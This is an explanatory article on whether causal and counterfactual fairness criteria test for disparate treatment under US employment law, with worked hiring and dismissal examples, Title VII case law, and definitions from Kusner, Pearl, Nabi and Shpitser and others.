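# Causal and Counterfactual Fairness as Tests for Disparate Treatment

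## The legal rule, the statistical tests and the claim for causal criteria

Causal fairness criteria test for discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and university admission by checking whether a decision would have been different if the person's race, sex or other protected attribute had been different. (A protected attribute is a characteristic that employers, lenders and others may not legally use as a ground for certain decisions.) Computer scientists have proposed these criteria mainly for automated systems, as an alternative to statistical criteria, which compare rates between groups. Several researchers hold that causal criteria are the better test under the US doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits treating a person worse because of a protected attribute.

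*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), a survey of fairness criteria, gives an example with twelve invented job applicants, five women and seven men. A program gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends hiring at 0.5 or above. One of the women and one of the men differ only in sex in the data. Both are 26 and married, with education level 8 and job experience 2. The man gets the job with a score of 0.5, but the woman scores 0.1 and is rejected.

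Whether her rejection is unlawful depends on why the program scored the two applicants differently. If it reads only those columns and always returns the same score for the same input, the difference must be due to sex. If it also reads their CVs, something in the CVs may explain the difference, and that may or may not be related to her being a woman.

### Two doctrines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, part of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, is the main federal statute on discrimination at work. It bars employers from refusing to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Disparate treatment is the plainest breach of that rule. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as an employer treating some people less favourably than others because of one of the listed attributes.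 The Court added that proof of a discriminatory motive is "critical", though a court can sometimes infer the motive from the mere fact of different treatment.

Disparate impact, the second doctrine, concerns practices that are neutral on their face but burden one group more than another without sufficient justification. Suppose the hiring program ignored sex but marked down every gap in employment, and suppose more women than men had such gaps. A rejected woman could then challenge the rule without proving any motive. She would have to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer would have to show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, and even then she could win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. (The statute still contains this doctrine, although an executive order of April 2025 told federal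 agencies to stop enforcing it.)

In a disparate impact case, a practice causes a gap between groups, whereas in a disparate treatment case, a protected attribute causes the decision about a person. The distinction matters in court because business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

Few employers admit that a protected trait caused their decision, so most plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence. Courts usually assess it through a sequence of steps named after the 1973 case *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*. *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the steps. The plaintiff first shows that she has a protected trait, that she suffered an adverse decision, that she was qualified, and that someone without the trait fared better. The rejected applicant in the example could probably show all of this,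 since the bar is low. The employer must then give a nondiscriminatory reason, which the plaintiff can try to show is a pretext. Some judges have criticized the sequence. In the *Ames* case itself, decided in June 2025, Justice Thomas wrote that it "lacks any basis in the text of Title VII" and reminded litigants that they are free to proceed without it.

Much of the argument in disparate treatment cases is about comparisons between people. A Stanford AI Lab blog post that compares the legal procedure with work in machine learning takes an example from federal guidance. A company fires a Black employee charged with theft, as its rules require, but only suspends white employees charged with the same offence. The difference suggests that race was the reason, unless the company can explain it. The comparison works because the employees are "similarly situated". The law does not define this phrase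 precisely, and its meaning depends on the kind of decision at issue.

Statistics can also support the inference, as they did in *Teamsters*. In March 1971 the trucking company in that case had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom 8 were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames, although the two groups made up about 9 percent of its 6,472 employees. Witnesses also described more than 40 specific incidents of discrimination. When one Black city driver asked to move to long-distance work, his manager said he did not feel the company was "ready for this right now". The U.S. Supreme Court found the proof sufficient, but it warned that statistics "are not irrefutable" and that their usefulness depends on the surrounding facts. It explained that a gross imbalance is often a sign of purposeful discrimination, although Title VII does not require a workforce to mirror the population. The imbalance was therefore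 evidence of the violation, and the violation itself was that the company treated people worse because of their race or national origin.

That leaves open how strong the causal link must be. Courts most often require but-for causation, meaning that the outcome would have been different without the attribute. Title VII also contains a looser standard, under which the attribute need only be "a motivating factor".

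### Statistical criteria

An auditor can compute a statistical criterion from recorded data alone. Let A be the protected attribute (0 for women and 1 for men in the hiring example), S the program's score and Ŷ its decision, with 1 for "hire". Y is the outcome the program is meant to predict, with 1 for an applicant labeled as a hire in the data. Much of the debate concerns three criteria.

Demographic parity requires the program to select both groups at the same rate:

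P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The program fails this test, since it hires two of the five women (0.40) and four of the seven men (0.57).

Equalized odds requires equal selection rates among people with the same actual outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among applicants labeled as hires in the data, the program picks three of five men but only one of three women. Among the other applicants, it picks half of the men and half of the women. It therefore passes only the second comparison.

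Calibration requires a given score to mean the same thing in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1), for every score s

Among people with a score of 0.5, half of the women and half of the men are labeled as hires in the data. At 0.1, the only woman and one of the two men are, so calibration fails too, though this means little with so few people. In practice, auditors group scores into bands and need far more data.

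These criteria can require conflicting decisions about the same applicants. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine twenty men, sixteen of them qualified, and twenty women, two of them qualified, competing for nine jobs. An employer who hires eight qualified men and one qualified woman satisfies equalized odds, because half of the qualified people in each group get a job. Demographic parity would require a nearly even split. In hiring, Y usually records what earlier managers decided, so a test that treats Y as the truth carries over any prejudice those managers had. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use Y, but it ignores real differences in qualification.

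None of the three formulas includes the reason for a decision, and for disparate treatment this matters more than the conflicts among them. In another of the survey's examples, two women and two men have identical profiles, and the program hires one woman and one man. The selection rates are equal, even after allowing for every recorded qualification. But two recruiters, one prejudiced against women and the other against men, could have produced the same record, and each rejected applicant would then have lost the job because of sex. The statute protects "any individual", so discrimination against one applicant does not offset discrimination against the other.

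### Causal graphs and interventions

To speak about reasons, an analyst has to add something that the data do not contain, namely an account of how each value came about. A structural causal model is a formal version of such an account. It has four parts: the observed variables, the unobserved background factors, a probability distribution over those factors, and one equation for each observed variable that says how its causes produce it. For the hiring program two of the equations might be

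Experience = f(A, Education, U)

Ŷ = g(A, Education, Experience)

where U covers everything else that affects a person's work history, such as illness or luck. The functions f and g can take any form.

A causal graph shows the same model as arrows from causes to effects, without the exact equations. A plausible graph for hiring, close to those in the survey, has arrows from sex to education and experience, from education to experience, and from all three to the decision. Experience is then a mediator, since sex influences it and it influences the decision. Sex perhaps influences experience because more women than men interrupt a career to raise children. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even where neither affects the other.

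An intervention, written do(A = a), sets a variable A to a chosen value a, regardless of its usual causes. The analyst replaces the equation that produces A with the constant a, which in the graph means deleting every arrow into A and keeping the arrows out of it. P(Y | A = a) is the distribution of an outcome Y among the people who happen to have A = a, while P(Y | do(A = a)) is the distribution of Y if everyone had A = a. In hiring, P(hired | woman) is the hiring rate among the women who applied, and P(hired | do(woman)) is the hiring rate if all the candidates had been women.

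*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), by the same three researchers, gives a numerical example about dismissing teachers. Y = 1 means that a school system dismisses the teacher. A is the level of the class at the start of the year (1 for high, 0 for low), and the system is suspected of punishing teachers for receiving weak classes. C is the school's neighbourhood (1 for high-income, 0 for low-income), and half of the schools are in each type. Neighbourhood is a confounder because it affects both the level of the class and the decision to dismiss. In high-income neighbourhoods 80 percent of classes start at a high level, compared with 20 percent in low-income neighbourhoods. The dismissal rates are as follows.

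| | High-level class (A = 1) | Low-level class (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood (C = 1) | 0.0675 | 0.25 |
| Low-income neighbourhood (C = 0) | 0.02 | 0.01 |

To find the ordinary conditional probability, the analyst weights each rate by the share of such classes that are in each neighbourhood:

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.0675 × 0.8 = 0.058

P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.058

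The two are equal, and demographic parity finds nothing wrong. An intervention calls for different weights. Assigning a teacher a weak class does not move the school, so each neighbourhood keeps its overall share of one half:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.0675 × 0.5 = 0.044

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.13

A low-level class makes dismissal about three times as likely. The plain comparison did not show this because the harsh treatment falls on the few teachers who have weak classes in high-income neighbourhoods. The difference between the last two figures, about 0.086, is the total effect of A on the decision, which is the change in the decision when A changes and all its consequences follow.

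The level of a class is not a protected attribute, however, and extending this example to race or sex is harder than it looks. Very little causes a person's sex, so a common cause of sex and a hiring decision is hard to find. A non-causal association between the two is more likely to come from how the applicant pool forms, for instance if a firm recruits women and men from different colleges. Race and national origin do share causes with schooling and wealth, since where a person's parents lived influences all of them.

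The result also depends on the direction of the arrows. Suppose every number above stays the same, but A is race and the arrow runs from race to neighbourhood, as it would where segregation steers people into particular districts. Neighbourhood is now a mediator. Setting A changes where people live, so the correct weights are again 0.2 and 0.8, and both interventional probabilities are 0.058. The total effect is zero, although the gap of 0.25 against 0.0675 within high-income neighbourhoods remains. This model and the earlier one fit every observed frequency equally well, so even a larger sample of the same kind could not show which way the arrow runs. Determining that requires knowledge from outside the data.

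### The claim and two senses of "reliable"

The claim that causal criteria are the best kind for disparate treatment comes from half a sentence in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*. In the section on earlier surveys, Makhlouf and colleagues criticize several of them for leaving out causal criteria, which they call "the most reliable category of notions in the disparate treatment legal framework". They give no argument for the claim there.

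Later in the survey, Makhlouf and colleagues briefly argue that to win a disparate treatment case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant used the protected attribute, directly or through a proxy, to reach the decision. (A proxy is a variable correlated with the attribute that can stand in for it, as a home address can for race.) She must therefore prove that A is a cause of Ŷ, and all the causal criteria measure causal effects. They repeat in their causal survey that plaintiffs have to demonstrate a causal connection between the attribute and the decision, so an association between the two is not enough.

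This argument fits the words of the statute but passes over a difficulty in the case law. In *Teamsters*, the Supreme Court called motive critical, and a program can respond to a proxy for sex without anyone intending it to. Some of what Makhlouf and colleagues count as indirect use of the attribute may therefore belong under disparate impact. The argument also supports causal criteria as a category without choosing among them, although they measure different effects and can give conflicting results for the same decision, as the total effect and the gap within neighbourhoods did when the arrow was reversed.

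Makhlouf and colleagues write that causal criteria are usable as long as the analyst has "a reliable and plausible causal graph", which typically takes expert knowledge of the field to build. Even with a correct graph, unobserved confounders can make a causal quantity unidentifiable, meaning that the analyst cannot compute it from the data and the stated assumptions.

A criterion can therefore be "reliable" in two senses. It can address the legal question, and it can give two competent auditors the same figure from the same records. Demographic parity does well in the second sense, since any auditor would calculate rates of 0.40 for the women and 0.57 for the men. It does poorly in the first, because a difference in rates is at most evidence of disparate treatment. Causal criteria address the reason for the decision, but two auditors who disagree about a single arrow in the causal graph can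 report a threefold effect or none at all from the same dismissal records. The half-sentence in the survey is most plausible as a claim about the first sense. Whether it also holds in the second depends on how well anyone can know the graph.

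## How counterfactual fairness and related causal criteria are defined

Causal criteria differ mainly in which routes from the protected attribute to the decision they count and in what they compare. Some compare averages over many people, while others compare one person's actual outcome with the outcome she would have had if her sex or race had been different.

A small model of the hiring program, with invented numbers, makes it possible to calculate these differences. A is sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), E is years of experience, H is the number of points the program awards for the hobbies on a CV, and S is the overall score:

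E = 4 + 2A + U

H = 1 + 2A + V

S = 5E + 3H + 4A

The program hires everyone who scores at least 40. U and V stand for everything else that affects a person's experience and hobbies. Both average zero and neither depends on sex.

Sex affects the score through three paths. The direct arrow from A to S gives men 4 points. The path through experience gives them another 10, because men average two more years of it and each year adds 5 points. The path through hobbies gives them 6 more, for a total of 20. Makhlouf and colleagues also use hobbies as an example of a trait that is irrelevant to the job but tends to reveal an applicant's sex.

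### Average effects

Let Ŷ(a) be the decision an applicant would have received if A had been a. The total effect from the dismissal example is then

TE = P(Ŷ(1) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)

where P(Ŷ(a) = 1) is another way of writing P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)). A total effect of zero means that the program would hire the same share of applicants if all of them were men as if all of them were women. The invented program fails this test as long as some applicants are close to the cutoff, since every woman would gain 20 points as a man.

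The effect of treatment on the treated, a name borrowed from medical research, makes the same comparison within one group. For women it is

ETT = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 0)

The last term is the rate at which the program actually hires women. The term before it is the rate at which the program would have hired those same women if they had been men.

Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate both measures with 24 imaginary applicants, 12 women and 12 men. They stipulate whether each applicant would have been hired as the other sex, which nobody could observe in reality. The employer hires five of the women and five of the men, so demographic parity holds. If all 24 had been women, the employer would have hired 12, and if all had been men, nine. The total effect is 9/24 − 12/24 = −1/8, in favour of women. Among the 12 actual women, four would have been hired as men, so the effect of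 treatment on the treated is 4/12 − 5/12 = −1/12.

These averages hide some effects on individuals. Two of the 12 women got jobs they would not have got as men, and one missed a job she would have got as a man, but the measure records only the difference. A total effect of zero could likewise hide opposite prejudices that cancel out, like those of the two recruiters.

### Counterfactual fairness

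Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give this last possibility as their reason for a stricter criterion, which applies to each individual. Let X be everything recorded about a person apart from A. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x, every actual value a and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a), for every outcome y

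Both sides describe the same person, with the same actual record. Only the imagined value of the attribute differs.

For example, a woman with five years of experience and 2 hobby points scores 5 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 31, and the program rejects her. Finding out what would have happened if she had been a man takes three steps.

1. Abduction: use her record to work out her background factors. From 5 = 4 + U and 2 = 1 + V, both U and V are 1.
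2. Action: apply the intervention do(A = 1).
3. Prediction: recalculate everything else with the same U and V. This gives E = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, H = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and S = 35 + 12 + 4 = 51.

She would have got the job if she had been a man, so the program is not counterfactually fair. In this model, the record determines U and V exactly. Often it does not, and abduction then gives a probability for each possible set of background factors. The formula therefore compares probabilities rather than single decisions.

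The man in this comparison has seven years of experience, while the woman has five. A real man with five years of experience and 2 hobby points is a different person. He has less of both than the average man, so his U and V are both −1. A program that scored applicants by 5U + 3V would give the woman 8 points whether she was a woman or a man, and would be counterfactually fair. But it would give the real man −8 points, even though his CV is identical to hers. The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) acknowledges that A will generally have an effect even on a counterfactually fair prediction when one compares different people who share the same X.

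### How to build a counterfactually fair predictor

A descendant of A is any variable that can be reached from A by following the arrows. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A. The action step changes only the equation for A. If a variable W is not a descendant of A, then neither A nor any of its descendants appears in the calculation of W. The background factors are the same in both worlds, so W has the same value in both, and so does any prediction based only on variables like W. The background factors are themselves non-descendants, which is why the program that scored 5U + 3V passed.

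The result gives a sufficient but not necessary condition. A predictor may use descendants of A, or even A itself, if the influence of A cancels out, and removing A from such a predictor can make it unfair. Kusner and colleagues show this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In the simplest linear version, the preference for red cars is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. An insurer that predicts accidents from X alone charges this group more because its members prefer red cars. An insurer that uses both X and A arrives at Ŷ = X − A = U, which does not change with race.

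The criterion also depends on which attributes are listed as protected. If race is listed but the mother's race is not, the criterion would allow a predictor to use the mother's race, because it is not a descendant of race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list is wrong and should include the causes of any protected attribute on it.

They describe three levels of assumptions for building a predictor:

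- **Level 1** uses only recorded variables that are not descendants of A. The analyst needs to know which variables lie downstream of A and nothing more, but for race or sex there may be few or no usable variables left.
- **Level 2** assumes unobserved factors that influence the recorded variables, such as a student's knowledge. The analyst estimates these factors from the data and uses the estimates as inputs.
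- **Level 3** assumes complete equations, for instance that each variable equals a function of its causes plus an error. The errors then become the inputs. The invented hiring model is of this kind.

Stronger assumptions let the predictor use more of the information in the record. At Level 2, the training procedure draws many possible values of each person's hidden factors, weighted by how well they match that person's record, and fits the predictor to those draws.

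Later work has relaxed the assumption that errors are additive. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, study programs that make a series of decisions about the same person, such as whether a patient should get a weekly call from a counsellor. They assume only that each variable rises with its background factor, so a person keeps the same rank within their group in the actual and counterfactual worlds. In the hiring example, a woman with more experience than 70 percent of women would, as a man, have had more than 70 percent of men.

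When the background factors can be determined exactly from the record, a predictor that uses only those factors also satisfies demographic parity, because the factors do not depend on A. In other cases, a predictor can satisfy one criterion but not the other. Researchers have disagreed about how close the two criteria are, as the title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) suggests.

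### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues first demonstrated their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted students' first-year average grades from their earlier college grades and their scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The protected attributes were race and sex, which the researchers believed influence all three measures, so no recorded variable qualified for Level 1.

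For Level 2, they assumed a single hidden factor, knowledge. In their graph, arrows run from race, sex and knowledge to each of the three measures, but none runs from race or sex to knowledge. They estimated each student's knowledge from the data and predicted first-year grades from that estimate alone. They called this model Fair K.

For Level 3 they dropped the hidden factor and treated each measure as the sum of an effect of race, an effect of sex and an error. They predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then calculated how much better or worse each student did than predicted. They used these differences as inputs to a model named Fair Add.

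They trained these and two ordinary models on 80 percent of the students and tested them on the rest. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which is lower for more accurate predictions.

| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Differences from expected results | 0.918 |

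Fair Add's error is about 5 percent higher than the full model's, and Fair K's is about 6 percent higher. These increases are modest, but without a baseline that predicts the same grade for everyone, it is hard to tell how much predictive power the fair models keep.

To check the two ordinary models for fairness, Kusner and colleagues used the Level 2 graph to generate students with their actual race and sex, then with a different race or sex. Changing Black, Asian or Mexican students to white shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference to either model because the fitted links from sex to grades and test scores were weak.

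Makhlouf and colleagues later repeated the check for race with a similar graph and also found that the gap was largest between Black and white students. In a second data set, of 1,994 US communities, they found a similar gap in predicted crime rates between Black and white communities, but judged the predictions fair when they compared Hispanic or Asian communities with white ones.

The check assumes that the graph is correct. Kusner and colleagues defend this as normal practice in causal machine learning, where such experiments test how a method performs on limited data when its assumptions hold. The experiment therefore shows that the method is workable, but it gives no evidence that the graph is right. The lack of an arrow from race to knowledge is an important example. If worse schools leave some Black students knowing less, the model has to treat the resulting lower scores as a direct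 effect of race, and the fair predictors remove that difference along with any bias in the exam.

### Direct and indirect effects

Counterfactual fairness takes into account every causal path from the protected attribute A to the decision. An employer might argue that a woman was rejected because she had less experience, and that the hiring program would have rejected a man with the same CV. To examine that argument, an analyst has to separate the direct path from those that run through other variables, such as experience.

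Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, does this with a double hypothetical. (Judea Pearl is the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs.) Let M be the mediators, here experience and hobbies, and let M(a) be the values they would take if A were a. Then Ŷ(1, M(0)) is the decision about an applicant whom the program treats as a man but whose experience and hobbies are what they would be if the applicant were a woman. The natural direct effect is

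NDE = P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)

and the natural indirect effect, which changes the mediators and leaves the direct path alone, is

NIE = P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)

For the rejected woman, changing only the direct path raises the score from 31 to 35, and the program still rejects her. Changing only the mediators raises it to 47, and the program hires her. The employer's reply is correct about her, but the program adds 4 points for being a man and would reject some other women only because they lack those points.

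Pearl calls these effects "natural" because each person keeps the mediator values she would naturally have. A controlled direct effect instead sets the mediators to the same chosen value for everyone, such as five years of experience. Natural and controlled direct effects can differ whenever the effect of sex depends on the level of experience.

The natural direct effect also clears up a puzzle in the dismissal example. With race as A, and an arrow from race to neighbourhood, the total effect was zero although the dismissal rates within high-income neighbourhoods were far apart. If there are no confounders, an analyst can calculate the direct effect by comparing the two races within each type of neighbourhood and weighting by where one of them works. For teachers with A = 1, of whom 80 percent work in high-income neighbourhoods, the direct effect of treating them as if A were 0 is

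(0.25 − 0.0675) × 0.8 + (0.01 − 0.02) × 0.2 = 0.144

If teachers with A = 1 were treated as if A were 0, their dismissal rate would rise from 0.058 to 0.202. The total effect does not show this because teachers with A = 0 mostly work in low-income neighbourhoods, where dismissals are rare, which exactly offsets the harsher treatment. The size of the effect also depends on which group is the baseline. Treating teachers with A = 0 as if A were 1 lowers their rate by only about 0.029, since few of them work where the treatment differs most.

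The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but they may not when the decision depends on a cutoff. For example, a woman with two years of experience and 4 hobby points scores 22. She would score 26 if only the direct path changed, 38 if only the mediators changed, and 42 if both changed. Only changing both would get her the job, so by Pearl's definitions her direct and indirect effects are both zero, but her total effect is 1. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, avoid this mismatch by defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which makes it 1 for this woman. Auditors who report an "indirect effect" therefore have to specify which definition they use.

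### Path-specific fairness

The natural indirect effect combines effects through experience, which matters for the job, with effects through hobbies, which probably do not. Nabi and Shpitser propose defining discrimination as the effect along the paths that the analyst judges unacceptable. That judgment depends on the setting, so a path from sex through a fitness test to a hiring decision may be acceptable for a construction job but not for an accounting job. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) had already treated direct and indirect discrimination as effects along separate sets of paths.

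If the direct path and the hobby path are unacceptable and the experience path is acceptable, the path-specific effect is

PSE = P(Ŷ(1, E(0), H(1)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1)

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a general procedure with two passes through the graph. The first pass calculates every variable with A at its original value. The second changes A and recalculates, but each variable takes new values only from causes that lie on a chosen path and keeps the old values from the rest. For the woman with a score of 31, experience stays at 5, hobby points rise to 4 and the direct bonus applies, so her score becomes 25 + 12 + 4 = 41 and she would have got the job. Whether her sex caused her rejection therefore depends on whether the hobby path is included.

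Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. Their criterion requires that the decision about a person be the same as it would have been if the attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 34 percent of female applicants. Admission rates within departments were about equal, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam consider the effect of sex through the choice of department fair, but plain counterfactual fairness would forbid it. Kusner and colleagues reach a similar view of the Berkeley case in their supplement, where they add a path-dependent version of their criterion.

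The two groups of researchers also differ on how to make a program comply. Nabi and Shpitser fit a model as closely as possible to the data while keeping the path-specific effect within chosen limits, ideally at zero. To make a prediction, their model then has to average over the variables on unfair paths. Chiappa and Gillam object that this discards useful information about the individual. They instead correct each person's record by setting A to a baseline value only on the unfair links.

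For example, a man with five years of experience and 4 hobby points scores 41 under the original program. With women as the baseline, the correction removes his 4-point bonus and two hobby points, which lowers his score to 31, the same as the woman's. With men as the baseline, her score rises to 41. Both corrections close the gap, but if the cutoff stays at 40, the program rejects both applicants under the first and hires both under the second.

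### Resolving variables and proxies

Judging every path in a large graph takes a lot of work. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) ask the analyst to label variables instead, and offer two criteria that start from opposite presumptions.

Under the first, any influence of A is suspect by default. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from A to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If experience is the only resolving variable in the hiring model, the program fails on two paths, the direct arrow from A and the path through hobbies. A program that scored applicants by 5E alone would pass.

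This criterion concerns whether paths exist, not how large their effects are. Suppose the program deducted 6 points from men to offset the 6 they gain from hobbies. The path-specific effect along these two paths would be zero, but the program would still exhibit unresolved discrimination because both paths would remain.

The other criterion takes a benevolent view and accepts any path unless it passes through a proxy. If hobbies are the proxy, the program exhibits no proxy discrimination when

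P(Ŷ = 1 | do(H = h)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(H = h′)), for all h and h′

Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on the proxy rather than on sex itself, because an experimenter can easily change a name or a line on a CV, but it is hard to say what changing a person's sex or race would involve.

The invented program fails because every hobby point adds 3 to the score. Dropping hobbies from the formula fixes this only because hobbies do not influence experience in this model. Suppose each hobby point also led to an extra half-year of experience, perhaps through people met at a sports club. Each hobby point would then still add 2.5 points to the score through experience. The program would have to subtract 2.5H to cancel this, which requires using hobbies as an input.

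Taken literally, the definition can miss a program that uses sex directly. Without hobbies, the original program becomes S = 5E + 4A, which exhibits no proxy discrimination based on hobbies even though it adds 4 points for men. Kilbertus and colleagues mostly consider predictors that do not take A as an input, so the problem does not arise in their main example. An auditor could catch the direct use of sex by treating the sex recorded on the application form as another proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) compares definitions of proxy discrimination based on correlation, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that there is no single clear one.

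### The ladder of causation

Pearl ranks questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs. Observation, at the bottom, covers all the statistical criteria. Intervention, in the middle, covers the total effect and the test for proxy discrimination. Counterfactuals, at the top, combine what happened to people with what would have happened to them otherwise. Counterfactual fairness, the effect of treatment on the treated, and the natural and path-specific effects are on this rung. The test for unresolved discrimination has no natural place on the ladder, because it is based on the arrows in the causal graph and involves no probability calculation.

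Higher rungs of the causal ladder require stronger assumptions. Kusner and colleagues concede that even complete experimental data could not in general confirm the equations behind a counterfactual, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results.

Many of these criteria are special cases of the formula in *PC-Fairness* (2019), which measures the effect of the protected attribute A along a chosen set of causal paths, for people who match a chosen set of facts. When all paths are included, the formula gives the total effect if no facts are specified, and the test for counterfactual fairness if a person's full record is specified.

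For each criterion, the table lists the forbidden paths from A to the decision. "Net" means that effects along different forbidden paths may cancel each other out.

| Criterion | Forbidden paths | Who is compared | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero total effect | All (net) | Whole population, on average | Intervention |
| Zero effect of treatment on the treated | All (net) | One group, on average | Counterfactual |
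| Counterfactual fairness | All (net) | Each individual | Counterfactual |
| Zero natural direct effect | The direct arrow | Whole population, on average | Counterfactual |
| Zero natural indirect effect | All paths through mediators (net) | Whole population, on average | Counterfactual |
| Zero path-specific effect | Paths the analyst considers unfair (net) | Whole population, on average | Counterfactual |
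| Path-specific counterfactual fairness | Paths the analyst considers unfair (net) | Each individual | Counterfactual |
| No unresolved discrimination | Every path without a resolving variable | Nobody; the test examines the graph | None |
| No proxy discrimination | Paths through a proxy (net) | Whole population, with the proxy changed | Intervention |

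## The case that causal criteria ask the question the law asks

Makhlouf and colleagues gave their argument for causal criteria in only a few lines, but other researchers have since published longer versions. These share three premises:

1. A decision is disparate treatment only if the person's protected attribute caused it.
2. Statistical criteria compare rates in recorded data, and rates alone cannot show what caused a decision.
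3. A causal criterion is, by definition, a condition on the effect that the attribute has on the decision.

If all three are true, an auditor looking for disparate treatment should use a causal criterion. Carey and Wu (2022) draw this conclusion in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, writing that statistical criteria fit disparate treatment cases poorly because plaintiffs usually have to show a causal connection between the attribute and the decision.

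### The legal wording

The first premise relies mainly on the words "because of". In the 2021 law review article *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang notes that both Title VII and the federal age discrimination statute use these words, and matches the but-for test to counterfactual fairness. On this reading, a decision that would have been different but for the person's protected attribute is both illegal discrimination and counterfactually unfair.

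In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) start from a different formula, taken from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. A plaintiff can prove disparate treatment by showing that a similarly situated person outside the protected class "would not have suffered the same fate". This could mean comparing two real people, like the man and woman with identical records in the first hiring example. Makhlouf and colleagues list a criterion of this kind, "causal discrimination", which requires a program to make the same prediction for any two people whose records differ only in the protected attribute. Few such pairs exist in most data, so when Verma and Rubin tested the criterion on loan decisions, they generated an otherwise identical applicant of the opposite sex for every real one.

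The formula could also mean comparing how one person was treated with how she would have been treated as a member of another group. The clearest judicial statement of that version is in *Cathy Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The judges wrote that the central question in any employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same".

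A white supervisor fired Carson, a white steelworker, and another white employee took her place. The trial court remarked that she could not make an initial case of race discrimination because her replacement was also white. The Seventh Circuit rejected that rule because discrimination law protects persons rather than classes. The judges imagined an employer that keeps Black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff, but keeps white workers in the top half. A Black worker at the 60th percentile would lose a job that a white worker of the same rank would keep. Hiring another Black worker later would not cure that discrimination, even though it would restore the workforce's racial makeup.

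The judges therefore used the counterfactual question to correct a test based on group membership, much as the researchers want to use it. Carson still lost. The company said she was a mediocre employee who could not get along with her co-workers, and she replied that a Black co-worker was more to blame. The judges answered that courts decide only "whether the real reason is race", not whether a dismissal was a sound business decision, and that she had too little evidence of a racial reason to justify a trial.

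The Seventh Circuit still uses the question, and repeated it almost word for word in *Kellie Wilson v. AIM Specialty Health* (2026). Wilson, a Black business analyst, had waited eight years for a promotion while some colleagues who were not Black rose faster. The judges spent most of the opinion on whether the company had lied about its reasons. They accepted that a jury could find those reasons mistaken and could find that a supervisor had mistreated Wilson. She lost because she had no evidence that the company's explanation was insincere, and sincerity is "the heart of the pretext inquiry".

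A manager's judgment can be sincere and still depend on an employee's race. Suppose a manager honestly believes that an employee is weak, but would have thought better of the same work from a white employee. A causal criterion would count this as discrimination because race made the difference, while a court that looks for a lie might not find discrimination.

Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, raise a related difficulty. They agree that causation is the idea behind most anti-discrimination laws, but they describe intent as the key question in disparate treatment, and an algorithm cannot have intent. They even doubt whether the doctrine applies to the non-human parts of a system. The first premise survives this objection because it makes causation only a necessary condition for disparate treatment. A plaintiff with a causal finding about a program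 might still have to connect it to the intent of the people who built or used the program.

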